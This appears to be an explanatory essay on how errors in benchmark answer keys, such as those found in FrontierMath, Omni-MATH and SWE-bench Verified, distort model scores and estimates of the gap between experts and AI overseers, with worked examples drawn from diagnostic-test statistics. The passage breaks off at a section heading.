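Reviewers of Humanity's Last Exam had only a few minutes for each question. Epoch AI, a non-profit research organisation, set out to check FrontierMath more strictly. FrontierMath is a collection of original mathematics problems that typically take specialists hours or days to solve. Expert mathematicians reviewed every problem, and a second review of a random subsample found errors in about one problem in 20. In June 2026, after an audit that used AI, Epoch AI corrected or removed 42% of the problems.

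### From one in 20 to two in five

*FrontierMath* (Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson, 2024) introduced a benchmark developed with more than 60 mathematicians, including professors, Fields medallists and International Mathematical Olympiad question writers. A program checks each answer, which is a whole number or another object that a computer can compare exactly. The problems are meant to be "guessproof", with less than a 1% chance of guessing the answer. Someone who gets a problem wrong will therefore hardly ever match a wrong key unless they make the same mistake as the problem's writer.

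Besiroglu and colleagues compared FrontierMath's estimated error rate of one in 20 with ImageNet's. The estimate for ImageNet also rose sharply once better-equipped checkers examined it.

A year later, Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* (2025) put the original estimate of the error rate at 7%, counting fatal ambiguities in the wording as well as faults in the key and the checking program. Epoch AI knew of uncorrected errors in 2% of problems but conservatively assumed 10%.

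The post used that assumption to estimate how much of the benchmark lay beyond current models. Models had solved 165 of the 290 private problems in Tiers 1–3, the easier levels, at least once across more than 100 runs. The post guessed that repeated attempts would never get them past 70%. Assuming that 10% of the problems had errors, that left 20% out of reach. If the error rate was about 42%, faulty problems could account for everything the models couldn't solve. As a further check, GPT-5 attempted ten unsolved problems 132 times each without matching the key once, but this would happen whether the problems were too hard or their keys were wrong.

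A few errors were found when models disagreed with the key. Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that staff found faults in two of Tier 4's research-level problems while testing GPT-5.2 models. Five versions of OpenAI's models had not received credit they deserved.

On 11 May 2026, a notice on Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* page reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Epoch AI believed that most of the flags were valid and promised new scores after a thorough human review. The notice doesn't say which AI systems did the checking or whether they were given the authors' solutions. Version 2 followed on 12 June. It corrected 123 problems in Tiers 1–3 and 12 in Tier 4, and removed five and seven respectively, according to the changelog in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026). These changes affected 147 of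 the original 350 problems (42%) and left 338. The share is higher than in May, so either the human reviewers found errors that the AI had missed or the AI review was still under way when the notice appeared.

The changelog doesn't separate wrong answers from flawed wording, so the share of mis-keyed problems may be well below 42%. The October 2025 results also suggest that the audit found both kinds of fault. Models had then never solved 125 of the 290 private problems, and the audit later found fault with 128 of the 300 in those tiers. Models had probably matched the key on some of the faulty problems, either because the key was right and the wording was flawed, or because a model had made the same mistake as the problem's author. Otherwise, they would have already solved nearly every sound problem.

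### Higher scores, similar rankings

Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) calls the errors "small but critical" and reports that models rank in a similar order on version 2 but score higher across the board. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 led with 87% on Tiers 1–3 and 88% on Tier 4. The identity predicts higher scores when a key's errors are hard to repeat.

Before-and-after figures for a single model are hard to find. Digital Applied's *FrontierMath v2* (2026), a post on a consultancy's blog, gives GPT-5.5's Tier 4 score as about 35.4% on the old version and 72.5% on the new one, and attributes most of the rise to the corrections. The two figures come from different sources, and the corrections can barely account for the gap. Two Tier 4 problems are public and don't count towards the score, so 35.4% means 17 of 48. Correcting 12 problems could add at most 12 right answers, for a total of 29 of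 the 41 private problems left in version 2, or 71%. To reach that, GPT-5.5 would have needed to get every corrected problem right, so some of the rise probably comes from differences between runs or settings.

A model trained on the solutions would instead lose points when the key was corrected, because it would have gained points by repeating the key's errors. OpenAI paid for FrontierMath and has access to most of its problems and solutions, but Epoch AI found no sign of such training when GPT-5.2 Pro attempted Tier 4. The model solved 10 of the problems held back from OpenAI (50%) and only 5 of the others (18%).

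### Why a second expert misses the same error

If 42% of the problems were already faulty in 2024, the second reviewers found only about one error in eight. This comparison is rough because the benchmark has changed since then and the two checks may have used different standards for what counts as an error. But the difference in standards would have to be very large to explain the gap.

A second expert is often a poor check on the first because both have learned to take the same things for granted. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (Wang, Bianchi et al., 2026) argues that specialists are the least likely to state their assumptions, and that annotators without the expertise can't do it for them. In research mathematics, few people can check a problem. The Fields medallist Timothy Gowers said that none of the FrontierMath problems he looked at were really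 in his area and that he had no idea how to solve them. Reviewers who do know an area have often read the same papers as the problem's author.

It also matters whether a reviewer solves the problem afresh or reads the author's solution, because a reader who follows the argument line by line is likely to accept a step that looks routine. AI checkers have this weakness when the mathematics is beyond them. *Hard2Verify* (2025) tested 29 models on finding errors in other models' solutions to very hard problems. Some models that scored above 60% on an older test of the same skill scored below 20% on this one, because the weaker models marked nearly every step as correct. Approval from such a checker is little evidence that the solution is right. This may partly explain why the FrontierMath audit came only in 2026, when models could solve many of the problems themselves.

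Comparing two reviewers' findings doesn't reveal an error that both miss. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by marking and releasing one catch, then counting the marked fish in a second. The same method can estimate how many errors remain in a key. Suppose a key has 100 errors, 50 of which depend on an assumption that everyone in the field makes. Two reviewers work separately, and both miss those 50. Each finds 40 of the other 50, with 32 in common. The estimated total is 40 × 40 / 32, or 50. The reviewers have found 48 errors between them, so they would conclude that two are left, when there are 52.

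### Rechecking only the disputes

The audit that takes the least work is to recheck only the questions on which the overseer disagrees with the key. In the earlier example, Protocol A repeats all ten of the key's errors, Protocol B corrects them all, and each gets ten of the other 90 questions wrong. The table shows what happens if an auditor who makes no mistakes rechecks one protocol's disagreements with the key and corrects any errors found in the key.

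| | Auditor rechecks A's disputes | Auditor rechecks B's disputes |
|---|---|---|
| Questions rechecked | 10 | 20 |
| Key errors found | 0 | 10 |
| A's score afterwards (true accuracy 80%) | 90% | 80% |
| B's score afterwards (true accuracy 90%) | 80% | 90% |

A disagrees with the key only where A is wrong, so the auditor confirms the key all ten times and may reasonably conclude that the key is sound. If the auditor instead lets each protocol contest its lost points and adjusts only that protocol's score, A stays at 90% and B rises to 90%, so they appear equally good.

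The effect of such an audit follows from the identity. Once the auditor has resolved every dispute correctly, the only errors left in the key are the ones that the overseer repeated. They make up a share *er* of all questions, and the overseer matches the key on every one of them. The score is then

score after rechecking disputes = a + er

Before the audit, the score was a + e(r − q), which could be too high or too low. The audit corrects for the points the overseer lost by being right where the key was wrong, but not for the points it gained by repeating the key's errors. The audited score is therefore too high unless the overseer repeated none of those errors.

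Suppose an answer key has ten errors in 100 two-option questions, and an AI judge with a true accuracy of 90% repeats five of them. The judge is wrongly marked right on those five questions and wrongly marked wrong on the other five, so its score of 90% happens to be correct. The auditor then rechecks the questions where the judge disagrees with the key and fixes the five errors that the judge didn't repeat. The key now has five errors, all shared with the judge, and the judge's score rises to 95%, five points above its true accuracy.

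An overseer who answered all 100 questions correctly would have scored 90% against the original key and would score 95% against the corrected one, the same as the judge both times. Halving the errors in the key does not separate the two overseers' scores, because they gave the same answers to the five corrected questions. Repeating the audit with the same judge would not help, because its five remaining disagreements with the key are all its own mistakes. The second audit would find no errors, and the key would appear correct even though five of its answers were still wrong.

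A different AI would find more errors only to the extent that it makes different mistakes. As of October 2025, models had solved 165 FrontierMath problems, and 140 of these had been solved by models in at least two of six groups of runs. Epoch AI concluded that even models from different developers don't have very different skills. The exception was ChatGPT Agent, the only system with a web search tool, which solved 14 problems that no other had. In an audit, too, access to different information may help more than another model of the same kind.

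Digital Applied finds it reassuring that the FrontierMath ranking held, and infers that the errors affected all models proportionally. But the ranking would also hold if the audit had corrected the answer-key errors that no strong model made and missed the ones that they all made. Epoch AI's procedure was better than rechecking disputes because the AI-assisted review covered the whole benchmark and people had the final say. How well it dealt with shared errors depends on whether those people also worked through the problems that the AI had not flagged.

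### Discrepant analysis

People in laboratory medicine argued about this kind of audit in the 1990s. New tests that amplify traces of an infection's DNA were often positive when culture, the older method, was negative. *Quantifying the bias associated with use of discrepant analysis* (Lipman and Astles, 1998) describes how laboratories commonly dealt with this. They ran both tests on every specimen, used a third test to settle disagreements, and then calculated the new test's accuracy from the result.

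The earlier example of 1,000 patients, 200 of whom have typhoid, shows the effect. Culture finds half of the 200 and gives no false positives. Suppose the third test is perfect.

| | True value | Scored against culture | After retesting disputes |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Errors independent** | | | |
| Sensitivity | 80% | 80.0% | 88.9% |
| Specificity | 90% | 82.2% | 90.2% |
| Overall score | 88% | 82.0% | 90.0% |
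| **Errors correlated at 0.4 among the sick** | | | |
| Sensitivity | 80% | 96.0% | 97.6% |
| Specificity | 90% | 84.0% | 90.4% |
| Overall score | 88% | 85.2% | 91.6% |

If their errors are independent, culture and the new test miss the same 20 sick patients. Nobody retests these patients, so they count as healthy people whom the new test correctly cleared. The retest finds the 80 sick patients whom only the new test had detected, which brings the number of sick patients in the calculation to 180 instead of 200. The new test detected 160 of them. If the errors are correlated, the two tests miss the same 36 patients, and the overall score is 3.6 points too high.

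Supporters of the method claimed that its estimates of specificity were typically less biased than estimates based on culture, and in this example they are. Hadgu (2001) disputed the claim in *Discrepant analysis*, using a typical published case to show that the method can substantially overestimate both sensitivity and specificity. The example above avoids overestimating specificity only because culture gives no false positives and the third test makes no mistakes. If the third test were another DNA test that reacted to the same contamination, it would confirm the new test's false positives.

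Hadgu also objected on principle that a new test should not be used to help decide who has the disease. In discrepant analysis, the new test's results determine which patients are checked again. Miller's work on the method supports Hadgu's conclusion that the estimates are biased.

Regulators took the criticism seriously. In March 2007 the US Food and Drug Administration issued its final *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests*. The notice for the guidance singles out discrepant resolution, another name for the method, among common inappropriate practices. *The American Society for Microbiology collaboration with the CDC*, a more recent paper on laboratory standards, still gives discrepant testing as an example of how a study can introduce bias.

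Laboratories can investigate disputed results without letting the outcome change the score. *Multicenter evaluation of the BIOFIRE Joint Infection Panel* reported additional tests on disputed specimens but calculated the panel's accuracy from the original results. Other researchers still change the reference. *Evaluation of the high-throughput RespiV PlexPlus multiplex assay* compared two tests for respiratory viruses, retested the disputed specimens with a third in June 2024, and used the majority result as the new reference.

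With a two-out-of-three rule, testing every specimen three times would give the same reference as running the third test only when the first two disagree, because the third can't outvote two that agree. Likewise, if researchers repair an answer key by majority vote among the key, an AI judge and a human reviewer, the human can't correct an error that the AI judge shares with the key.

### Questions that better models get wrong

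A dispute between one overseer and the key is only one warning sign. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks*, the source of the earlier "constant rate" example, uses the pattern of many models' results to find faulty questions. It starts from a table with a row for each model and a column for each question. Each cell holds a 1 if the model's answer matched the key and a 0 if it didn't.

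The method assumes that a model's average score captures everything about its ability that matters for the test. It follows that the probability of matching the key on a question depends only on the difference between the model's ability and the question's difficulty, and rises with ability. Psychologists call this the Rasch model. Under this model, no two questions should be negatively correlated, and each question should correlate positively with the total score. A question that breaks this pattern is suspect because its key may be wrong. If strong models lose the point by finding the true answer, while weak ones sometimes match the wrong key by accident, success on that question goes with failure on others.

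The researchers combined this idea with expert review on nine benchmarks, including medical, mathematical and Thai-language questions. Experts inspected the 50 most suspicious questions in each. In the benchmark where they found the most faulty questions, the total was 42 of the 50 (84%). Faults include ambiguous wording and bad automatic grading as well as wrong answer keys.

The 84% is precision, the share of flagged questions that are faulty. It doesn't show what share of the faulty questions the method flags, and it can't find some of them at all:

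- If no model matches the key, the column contains only zeros, and there is nothing to correlate. Many wrong keys on a guessproof benchmark such as FrontierMath would look like this, and so would those that survive a filter for hard questions.
- If every model makes the same mistake as the key, the column contains only ones and the question looks easy.
- If better models repeat an error more often, as the larger ImageNet networks did, the correlation is positive and the question looks like a good one.

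Sound questions can also look suspicious. If a test requires two different skills, a question about one may correlate negatively with questions about the other. A question with a correct key will also be flagged if strong models share a misconception about it that weak models lack.

The researchers could also measure how many known faults the method caught on one benchmark, the school mathematics test GSM8K, because earlier work had identified 88 invalid questions among 997. The method found more of these than simpler methods did when reviewers could inspect only a few questions, but the gains levelled off as they inspected more, and no single statistic found them all. The earlier work had searched for errors where models' predictions varied, so errors that all models shared were unlikely to be among the 88. The list therefore could not show whether the new method misses such errors.

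Correcting GSM8K also changed its model ranking more than the FrontierMath audit changed FrontierMath's. DeepSeek-R1 rose from third-lowest to second place on GSM8K. Leading models score almost perfectly on GSM8K, so faulty questions account for much of the small difference between their scores.

The team also had an AI, OpenAI's o1, do the first review. According to a summary on the Stanford AI Lab blog, o1 identified invalid questions among the first 100 in GSM8K with 98% precision. People had judged about 30 of the 100 invalid, but 93% of these were grading faults, such as a program that rejected "$4.00" because the answer key was "4". Only about one was a wrong key, so the result shows that an AI can recognise two ways of writing the same number but hardly tests whether it can find an expert's mistake.

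Wang and colleagues had an AI agent read 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks, along with their files and grading rules. The agent reported a major problem in 25.7% of the tasks. The researchers write that a clean test set for such an auditor is extremely scarce, because the experts who could produce one are usually the people who wrote the benchmark and overlooked its faults. They instead compared the agent's findings with repairs that the maintainers of a programming benchmark had made independently. The agent found 14 of 21 such faults, or 17 counting partial matches. So it missed between a fifth and a third of these known faults, and how many it misses among faults that people haven't noticed is unknown.

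### Checking a random sample

An auditor can draw questions at random, regardless of who agreed with the key, instead of letting a model choose which ones to recheck. After establishing the true answers with better evidence, the auditor can estimate the key error rate and each overseer's repeat and correction rates.

Wrong keys are too few to estimate precisely how often the overseer repeats them. If a sample of 100 questions contains ten wrong keys, the 95% confidence interval for the key error rate runs from about 6% to 17%. If the overseer repeated five of those ten errors, the interval for the repeat rate runs from about 24% to 76%, which is too wide to show whether the score is too high or too low.

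Rechecking all the disputes and a random sample of the agreements is more efficient than a full audit. Protocol A agrees with the key on 90 of its 100 questions, and ten of those 90 are mis-keyed. An auditor who rechecks 30 of the 90, chosen at random, will find three or four errors on average and has only about a 1% chance of finding none. Multiplying the number of errors found by three gives a fair estimate of the undeserved points. With the ten disputes, the auditor rechecks 40 questions instead of 100.

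Random selection doesn't help catch mistakes that the checkers share with the author. Epoch AI's second reviews in 2024 covered a random subsample of problems and found errors in only about 5%. The random subsample avoided selection bias, but the reviewers were mathematicians much like the authors. A sample is most useful when the checker has a different source of evidence, such as a computation that doesn't follow the author's solution or, for the knee, an MRI scan.

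In mathematics, a computer can sometimes supply that evidence. Each task in *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) is to prove or disprove one of 68 conjectures that were still open in August 2026, and to write the proof in Lean, a programming language in which software checks every logical step. No expert has to know the answer in advance, so there is no answer key that could contain mistakes, but someone still has to translate each conjecture into Lean correctly. GPT-6 Astra, one of the five systems tested, scored 3%.

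## Scores split by difficulty: the Omni-MATH-2 problems

Most mathematics tests compare a model's final answer with a reference answer, and many report separate scores for easy and hard problems. Oversight researchers need the same breakdown, because a protocol that works only on easy questions won't help when no expert is available. But if the answer key or the grading program has more errors on the hard questions, part of any drop in score comes from grading errors.

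*Omni-MATH* (Gao, Song and colleagues, 2024) is a collection of 4,428 mathematics competition problems, from introductory contests to the International Mathematical Olympiad. For *Benchmarks Saturate When the Model Gets Smarter Than the Judge*, Ballon, Algaba and colleagues (2026) cleaned the collection by hand to make Omni-MATH-2. A mathematician read every problem statement twice. The team edited 647 problems (14.6%), for example to restore missing information, and tagged 247 (5.6%) as non-standard because they depended on an image, asked for a proof or an estimate, or were not usable questions. The other 4,181 problems make up a clean set with short reference answers.

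The tagged problems show some of what the cleaning removed. In the original competitions, 61 of them came with an image, which was usually missing from the collection. GPT-5 replied to 28 of these that it didn't have enough information, and a manual check confirmed this. One automatic grader marked all 28 replies wrong, and another marked 27 wrong.

### Two graders for the same answers

Five models answered the clean problems, and two other models graded every answer by comparing it with the reference answer. The graders were Omni-Judge, a small open model that Gao and colleagues had trained on GPT-4o's verdicts, and OpenAI's GPT-5 mini. Ballon and colleagues sorted the problems into four tiers using the difficulty ratings in the original collection. The last four columns of the table give Omni-Judge's score minus GPT-5 mini's score, in percentage points.

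| Model | Omni-Judge | GPT-5 mini | Tier 1 (easiest) | Tier 2 | Tier 3 | Tier 4 (hardest) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 83.4% | 89.9% | −3.3 | −4.7 | −8.7 | −12.0 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 87.0% | 86.9% | −1.5 | −1.4 | +1.1 | +3.9 |
| GPT-5 | 83.5% | 84.5% | −2.3 | −2.0 | −1.6 | +2.3 |
| DeepSeek v3.2 | 77.5% | 83.0% | −3.1 | −4.7 | −5.9 | −9.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 74.9% | 79.3% | −2.5 | −3.9 | −5.7 | −6.7 |

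For three of the models, the difference between the graders grows steadily with difficulty and is two to four times as large in the hardest tier as in the easiest. For Kimi K2 Thinking, the difference is also largest in the hardest tier, but there Omni-Judge gives the higher score. For GPT-5, the difference is 2.3 points in both the easiest and hardest tiers, but with opposite signs.

Two graders can give a model similar scores while disagreeing on many of its answers. GPT-5 mini and Omni-Judge disagreed on 338 of GPT-5's answers, about 8%, but the scores they gave it differ by only about one point, or about 44 problems. GPT-5 mini must therefore have accepted about 190 answers that Omni-Judge rejected, and rejected about 150 that Omni-Judge accepted.

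Two mathematicians examined a random 100 of the 338 disagreements. In 14 cases they found a fault in the dataset. Of the 84 other disagreements that they could attribute to one grader, Omni-Judge was wrong in 81 (96.4%). It usually erred by misjudging whether two expressions were equal. For example, it rejected (3 + √93)/6 although this equals the reference answer, 1/2 + √93/6.

The 96.4% is a share of disagreements only. Of all 338 GPT-5 answers, the audit suggests that Omni-Judge misjudged about 7% and GPT-5 mini about 1%, leaving aside any that both misjudged. The mathematicians consulted a group of models, including GPT-5, on at least some hard cases, so their verdicts may not be fully independent of the model under test. This is unlikely to change the overall picture, because most of the judges' errors were plain failures of algebra.

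In this case the errors come mostly from the grader, not the key. A second grader can expose such an error because both have the same correct reference answer, whereas a wrong reference answer misleads every grader that follows it. But errors in a key, like the grader's, can be more common on hard problems and can lower some models' scores more than others'. Replacing GPT-5 mini with Omni-Judge as the grader shifts the comparison between Gemini 3 Pro and Kimi K2 Thinking in Kimi's favour, by 1.8 points in the easiest tier and 15.9 points in the hardest.

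### The reference answers nobody revised

The 14 dataset faults included 11 wrong or incomplete reference answers. One problem asks for all pairs of positive integers (m, n) such that mn − 1 divides m² + n². The reference answer lists (2, 1), (3, 1), (1, 2) and (1, 3). But (9, 2) also works, since 17 divides 85, and so do infinitely many other pairs. The reference solution finds the smallest pairs and treats them as the only ones. GPT-5 gave the complete answer. GPT-5 mini marked it wrong, following its instructions to trust the reference answer. Omni-Judge marked it right, but only because it wrongly treated the infinite family as equivalent to the four pairs.

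Across the 14 faulty problems, the mathematicians counted nine wrong verdicts by GPT-5 mini and five by Omni-Judge. GPT-5 mini, otherwise the better grader, did worse here because a grader that applies the key faithfully also repeats the key's errors.

If 11% of all 338 disagreements involve a faulty reference answer, the clean set contains at least about 37 such answers, affecting just under 1% of its problems. The true number is probably higher, because the mathematicians checked only disputed answers, and the graders would seldom have disputed an answer when GPT-5 made the same mistake as the key.

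Some of the answers also began as a consensus among users of a competition mathematics forum. For 888 of the problems, Gao and colleagues took solutions posted there and kept a problem only if they could extract at least three answers and all agreed. Annotators then compared the result with the forum's most frequent answer. This process removes careless mistakes but would miss a mistake that most users make.

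Ballon and colleagues did not revise the reference answers systematically, partly because they could not determine the correct answers to some of the hardest problems. So nobody knows how the answer key's error rate changes from one difficulty tier to the next.

### The identity at each level of difficulty

Experts probably make more errors when they write answer keys for harder questions, although a careful review would remove some of them. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2024) cites estimates that experts answer about 90% of questions correctly on MMLU and at most 72% on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science. The pattern is not universal. When *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?* (2026) matched its questions to an earlier re-annotation, 6.25% had been flagged for a possible error, but the rate was lower in science, technology,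 engineering and mathematics (4.7%) than in other subjects (7.0%).

The identity for observed scores holds for any set of questions, so it applies separately to the easy and the hard questions, each with its own true accuracy, key error rate and repeat rate. Suppose every question has two options, and the key is wrong on 2% of the easy questions and 20% of the hard ones. The experts give the true answer on 98% of the easy questions and 80% of the hard ones, and they repeat every error in the key, as they would if they had written it. The overseer gives the true answer on 96% of the easy questions and 80% of the hard ones, and repeats a quarter of the key's errors.

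| | Easy questions | Hard questions |
|---|---|---|
| Key error rate | 2% | 20% |
| Experts' true accuracy | 98% | 80% |
| Overseer's true accuracy | 96% | 80% |
| **True gap** | **2 points** | **0 points** |
| Experts' observed score | 98% + 2% × (2 × 1 − 1) = 100% | 80% + 20% × (2 × 1 − 1) = 100% |
| Overseer's observed score | 96% + 2% × (2 × 0.25 − 1) = 95% | 80% + 20% × (2 × 0.25 − 1) = 70% |
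| **Observed gap** | **5 points** | **30 points** |

The oversight gap, the difference in score between experts and overseer, closes as the questions get harder, but a researcher who has only the scores would conclude that it grows sixfold. Out of 100 hard questions, the overseer correctly answers 65 of the 80 that are correctly keyed and 15 of the 20 that are mis-keyed, for a total of 80. Under the answer key, it scores only 70, made up of those 65 and the five mis-keyed questions on which it made the same error as the experts.

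With two options, subtracting one overseer's identity from the other's gives

observed gap = true gap + 2e(r<sub>experts</sub> − r<sub>overseer</sub>)

The distortion is twice the key error rate times the difference in repeat rates. If that difference stays at 0.75, as in the example, each additional percentage point of key errors adds 1.5 points to the observed gap.

Experts who repeat every error in the key are an extreme case. If other experts with the same true accuracy took the exam and repeated 60% of the key's errors, they would score 98.4% on the easy questions and 84% on the hard ones. The observed gap would then grow from 3.4 points to 14 between the easy and hard questions, which is still misleading but about half as large as in the extreme case.

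The distortion can also make a protocol seem to hold up better on hard questions than it does. An AI overseer might repeat every error in the key, while independent experts repeat only a quarter. With the same true accuracies, the overseer would score one point above the experts on the easy questions and 30 points above them on the hard ones. Independent errors multiply any gap by 1 − 2e, so a constant true gap of ten points would look like 9.6 points on the easy questions and six on the hard ones.

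Hase and colleagues' own experiment could have this problem. They trained some models on easy questions and others on hard questions, then tested all of them on hard questions. Training on easy questions recovered 70% to 100% of the benefit of training on hard ones. If the answers to the hard training and test questions contained the same experts' habitual errors, the models trained on hard questions could have gained points by repeating those errors, as the ImageNet classifiers did. This would make training on easy questions look worse than it is, which would bias the result against the paper's main conclusion. Hase and colleagues simulated wrong labels in the training data, but they acknowledge that their evaluation depends on reliable human labels.

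### When the key decides what counts as hard

So far, the difficulty tiers have come from outside the experiment. Many researchers instead call a question hard when models or people disagree with its answer key, which moves questions with wrong keys into the hard group. Splitting scores by difficulty this way has the same problem as the filter for Humanity's Last Exam.

Sorting alone can create a gap that widens with difficulty. For example, if 1,000 two-option questions are all equally hard and 50 have wrong keys, a model might give the true answer 90% of the time, whatever the question. If the questions on which it matches the key count as easy and the rest as hard, the hard group contains 95 correctly keyed questions that the model got wrong and 45 mis-keyed questions that it got right.

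The experts and the overseer now take the examination. The experts answer every sound question correctly and repeat all 50 errors. The overseer gives the true answer on 95% of the questions in each group, independently of the model that sorted them. Both have a true accuracy of 95% overall.

| | "Easy" group (860 questions) | "Hard" group (140 questions) |
|---|---|---|
| Mis-keyed questions | 5 (0.6%) | 45 (32%) |
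| Experts' true accuracy | 99.4% | 67.9% |
| Overseer's true accuracy | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| Experts' observed score | 100% | 100% |
| Overseer's observed score | 94.5% | 66.1% |

On the supposedly hard questions, the overseer is actually 27 points better than the experts but scores 34 points worse, even though all the questions were equally hard. If wrong keys are also more common on questions that really are difficult, the two effects add up.

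This happens with real tests such as SWE-bench Verified, which asks models to repair faults in open-source software and uses a test suite as the answer key. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of the 27.6% of tasks that models often failed. At least 59.4% of those had flawed tests that rejected working solutions. These tasks alone make up about 16% of the benchmark, and defining hard tasks by models' failures would put them all in the hard group. The audit didn't cover the tasks that models usually passed, so it doesn't show how much rarer the flaws are there. OpenAI later audited the successor, SWE-Bench Pro, and again drew on records of models' failures to flag suspect tasks.

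The hard part of QuALITY, the story-comprehension test, also depends on the key, since it consists of questions that hurried readers mostly got wrong.

Hard items and mis-keyed items only partly overlap, so discarding everything that models fail isn't a solution. *A Human-in-the-Loop Label Error Detection Framework Applied to Arabic-Script HTR Datasets* (2026) ranked lines of handwriting by how badly a model misread them. Clean lines mostly had low error and mislabelled lines mostly had high error, while difficult but correctly labelled lines fell in between and overlapped with the mislabelled ones.

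Statistical models of test results can separate the two better than failure counts can, because they also factor in who fails. *β³-IRT* (2019) estimates each item's difficulty and its discrimination, which is how strongly success depends on ability. On artificial data, the items with negative discrimination, where abler classifiers did worse, were mostly mislabelled. These items appeared very difficult when discrimination was held constant, but easy when it could be negative. The method needs training data that already has very few errors.

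Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, tested a related idea on 114 models and about 21,000 questions from seven benchmarks. Their model gives the probability that a model of ability θ matches the key:

P = c + (d − c) × σ(a(θ − b))

Here b is the question's difficulty, a its discrimination, and σ a curve that rises smoothly from 0 to 1. The floor c relates to the chance of matching the key by guessing. The ceiling d is the chance that an arbitrarily strong model matches the key. A hard question with a sound key has a high b and a d close to 1, because strong enough models match the key. A mis-keyed question has a d close to c.

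To find suspect questions, Land and Bikel fitted each question twice, with the ceiling fixed at 1 and at 0, and compared how well each version explained the results. The zero ceiling explained them better for 874 questions. Of these, 81% were mislabelled or had no clear best answer, compared with 3% of the others. Of the 200 most suspect questions, 95% were mislabelled.

Those percentages depend on GPT-5.4, which combined the judgments of several strong models to decide which labels were wrong. The method flags questions on which strong models reject the key, and strong models also confirmed the flags, so errors the models share would raise its apparent precision. Land and Bikel also treated all the GPQA keys as correct because the questions are hard to judge without expertise, so the figures are weak evidence about expert-written questions. A sound question that even the best models get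 wrong can also have a low ceiling, so the method is least reliable on questions at the limit of what models can do.

### Grading difficulty without the key

The simplest remedy is to rate the difficulty of questions before anyone answers them. Gao and colleagues used the 0-to-10 ratings of competition problems from a page on Art of Problem Solving, the website that also supplied the forum answers. These ratings don't depend on a model's answer or the reference answer, so a wrong key can't push a problem into a harder tier. For competitions the page doesn't cover, GPT-4o assigned ratings by analogy with the listed ones, so those ratings depend on a model's judgment of difficulty.

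Such ratings are coarse. In Gao and colleagues' original results, GPT-4o scored 68% on problems rated 1 to 3 and 25% on those rated 3 to 5, but fell only to 22% and 16% on the two harder groups. Ratings also describe the problem as the contestants saw it. One problem rated 1 asks for the perimeter of a shape but had lost its figure, so nobody can solve it from the text alone. It still stayed in the easiest group, where it lowered the scores of models that noticed the omission.

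Researchers can instead measure difficulty by how long skilled people take on each question, which works across subjects. But people who share a misconception may answer quickly and confidently, so a trick question can look easy. The timings must also include people whose answers didn't match the key, because otherwise the difficulty ratings again depend partly on the key.

In mathematics, difficulty can be measured by the length of the proof or the number of reasoning steps, which are easy to count and need no test-takers. Hase and colleagues counted steps in school problems, calling those with two or three easy and those with six to 11 hard. But the count usually comes from the key's own worked solution. The solution to the divisibility problem above stops too early, at the smallest pairs, so counting its steps would make a mis-keyed problem look easier than it is. A long calculation may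 also be routine, and a short proof may depend on an idea that few people would have. *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?* found that its computed measure of difficulty was weakly related to the number of annotated steps in school problems after controlling for question length. On a set of competition problems, the measure no longer followed people's difficulty ratings once length was taken into account.

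Model results can still be useful for sorting questions by difficulty if they come from a different group of models than the one being tested. The same study estimated the difficulty of MMLU questions separately from 99 older models and 606 newer ones, and the two sets of estimates had a correlation of 0.83. Older models' results could therefore be used to sort the questions for a test of newer ones. This keeps the newer models' luck from affecting the sorting, but it doesn't correct for errors in the answer key, because a wrong key makes a question look hard for both generations.

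Hase and colleagues compared seven measures of difficulty: school grade, expert rating, the type of thinking required, question length, answer length, the number of steps, and how poorly models predicted the key's answer, which depends on the key. The measures were only weakly correlated, although models did worse on harder questions by each of them. A researcher who finds a widening gap with one measure can therefore check it with another that has a different weakness, for example a rating with a solving time. If the gap widens only when models' failures define the hard group, mis-keyed questions are the likely cause.

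None of these measures removes wrong keys from the hard questions. They only stop the sorting from adding more.

### When a widening gap is real

A gap that grows with difficulty is still credible if the growth is larger than errors in the key could explain. The observed gap at each level can be wrong by at most twice the key error rate, so the apparent growth can be wrong by at most twice the sum of the two rates. In the example with key error rates of 2% and 20%, the limit is 44 points, so key errors could account for all of the growth if it were 25 points. If an audit showed rates of 1% and 4%, the limit would be 10 points, and at least 15 of the 25 points would be real.

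An audit can establish such a limit with a modest sample. If a checker with independent evidence examines 100 hard questions drawn at random and finds no wrong key, the error rate among the hard questions is probably below 3%. The same result for the easy questions would limit the distortion to about 12 points. Each difficulty level has to be checked separately, because the average error rate for the whole exam can hide a much higher rate among the hard questions. The grader also needs checking at each level, since a program that grades easy answers reliably may not recognise a hard answer written in an unusual form.

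Experts who score close to 100% on questions that specialists often get wrong have probably been scored against their own answers. Researchers can avoid this by having one group write the key and another, preferably with different training, take the test. If the experts and the overseer then repeat the key's errors at about the same rate, the distortion cancels at every difficulty level, however many errors the key contains. Researchers can confirm this only with questions whose key errors are known.

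Where better evidence exists, the most direct approach is to compare scores only on verified questions. Guo started with 5,735 ImageNet pictures that at least 50 of 66 classifiers got wrong. Another 36 models scored 22% on them, and about half of their errors were on pictures with wrong labels. Two separate relabelling projects agreed that 444 of the pictures showed only the labelled object. The same 36 models scored 44% on those. The pictures were hard, but the original score had made the models look half as good as they were. Verification also left fewer than one picture in 12, and pictures that careful people agree on may be easier than the rest, so a verified subset can understate how much performance falls.

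## AI judges that make the same mistakes

Few people can verify a hard answer key, so researchers increasingly use AI models to draft or check the keys and to act as overseers. This does little harm if the models make different mistakes, but if they make the same ones, an AI overseer is marked correct for repeating an error that a related model left in the key. Several studies have measured how often models share errors with each other, but estimates of how often they share errors with the experts who write most keys are largely inferred.

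### Choosing the same wrong answer

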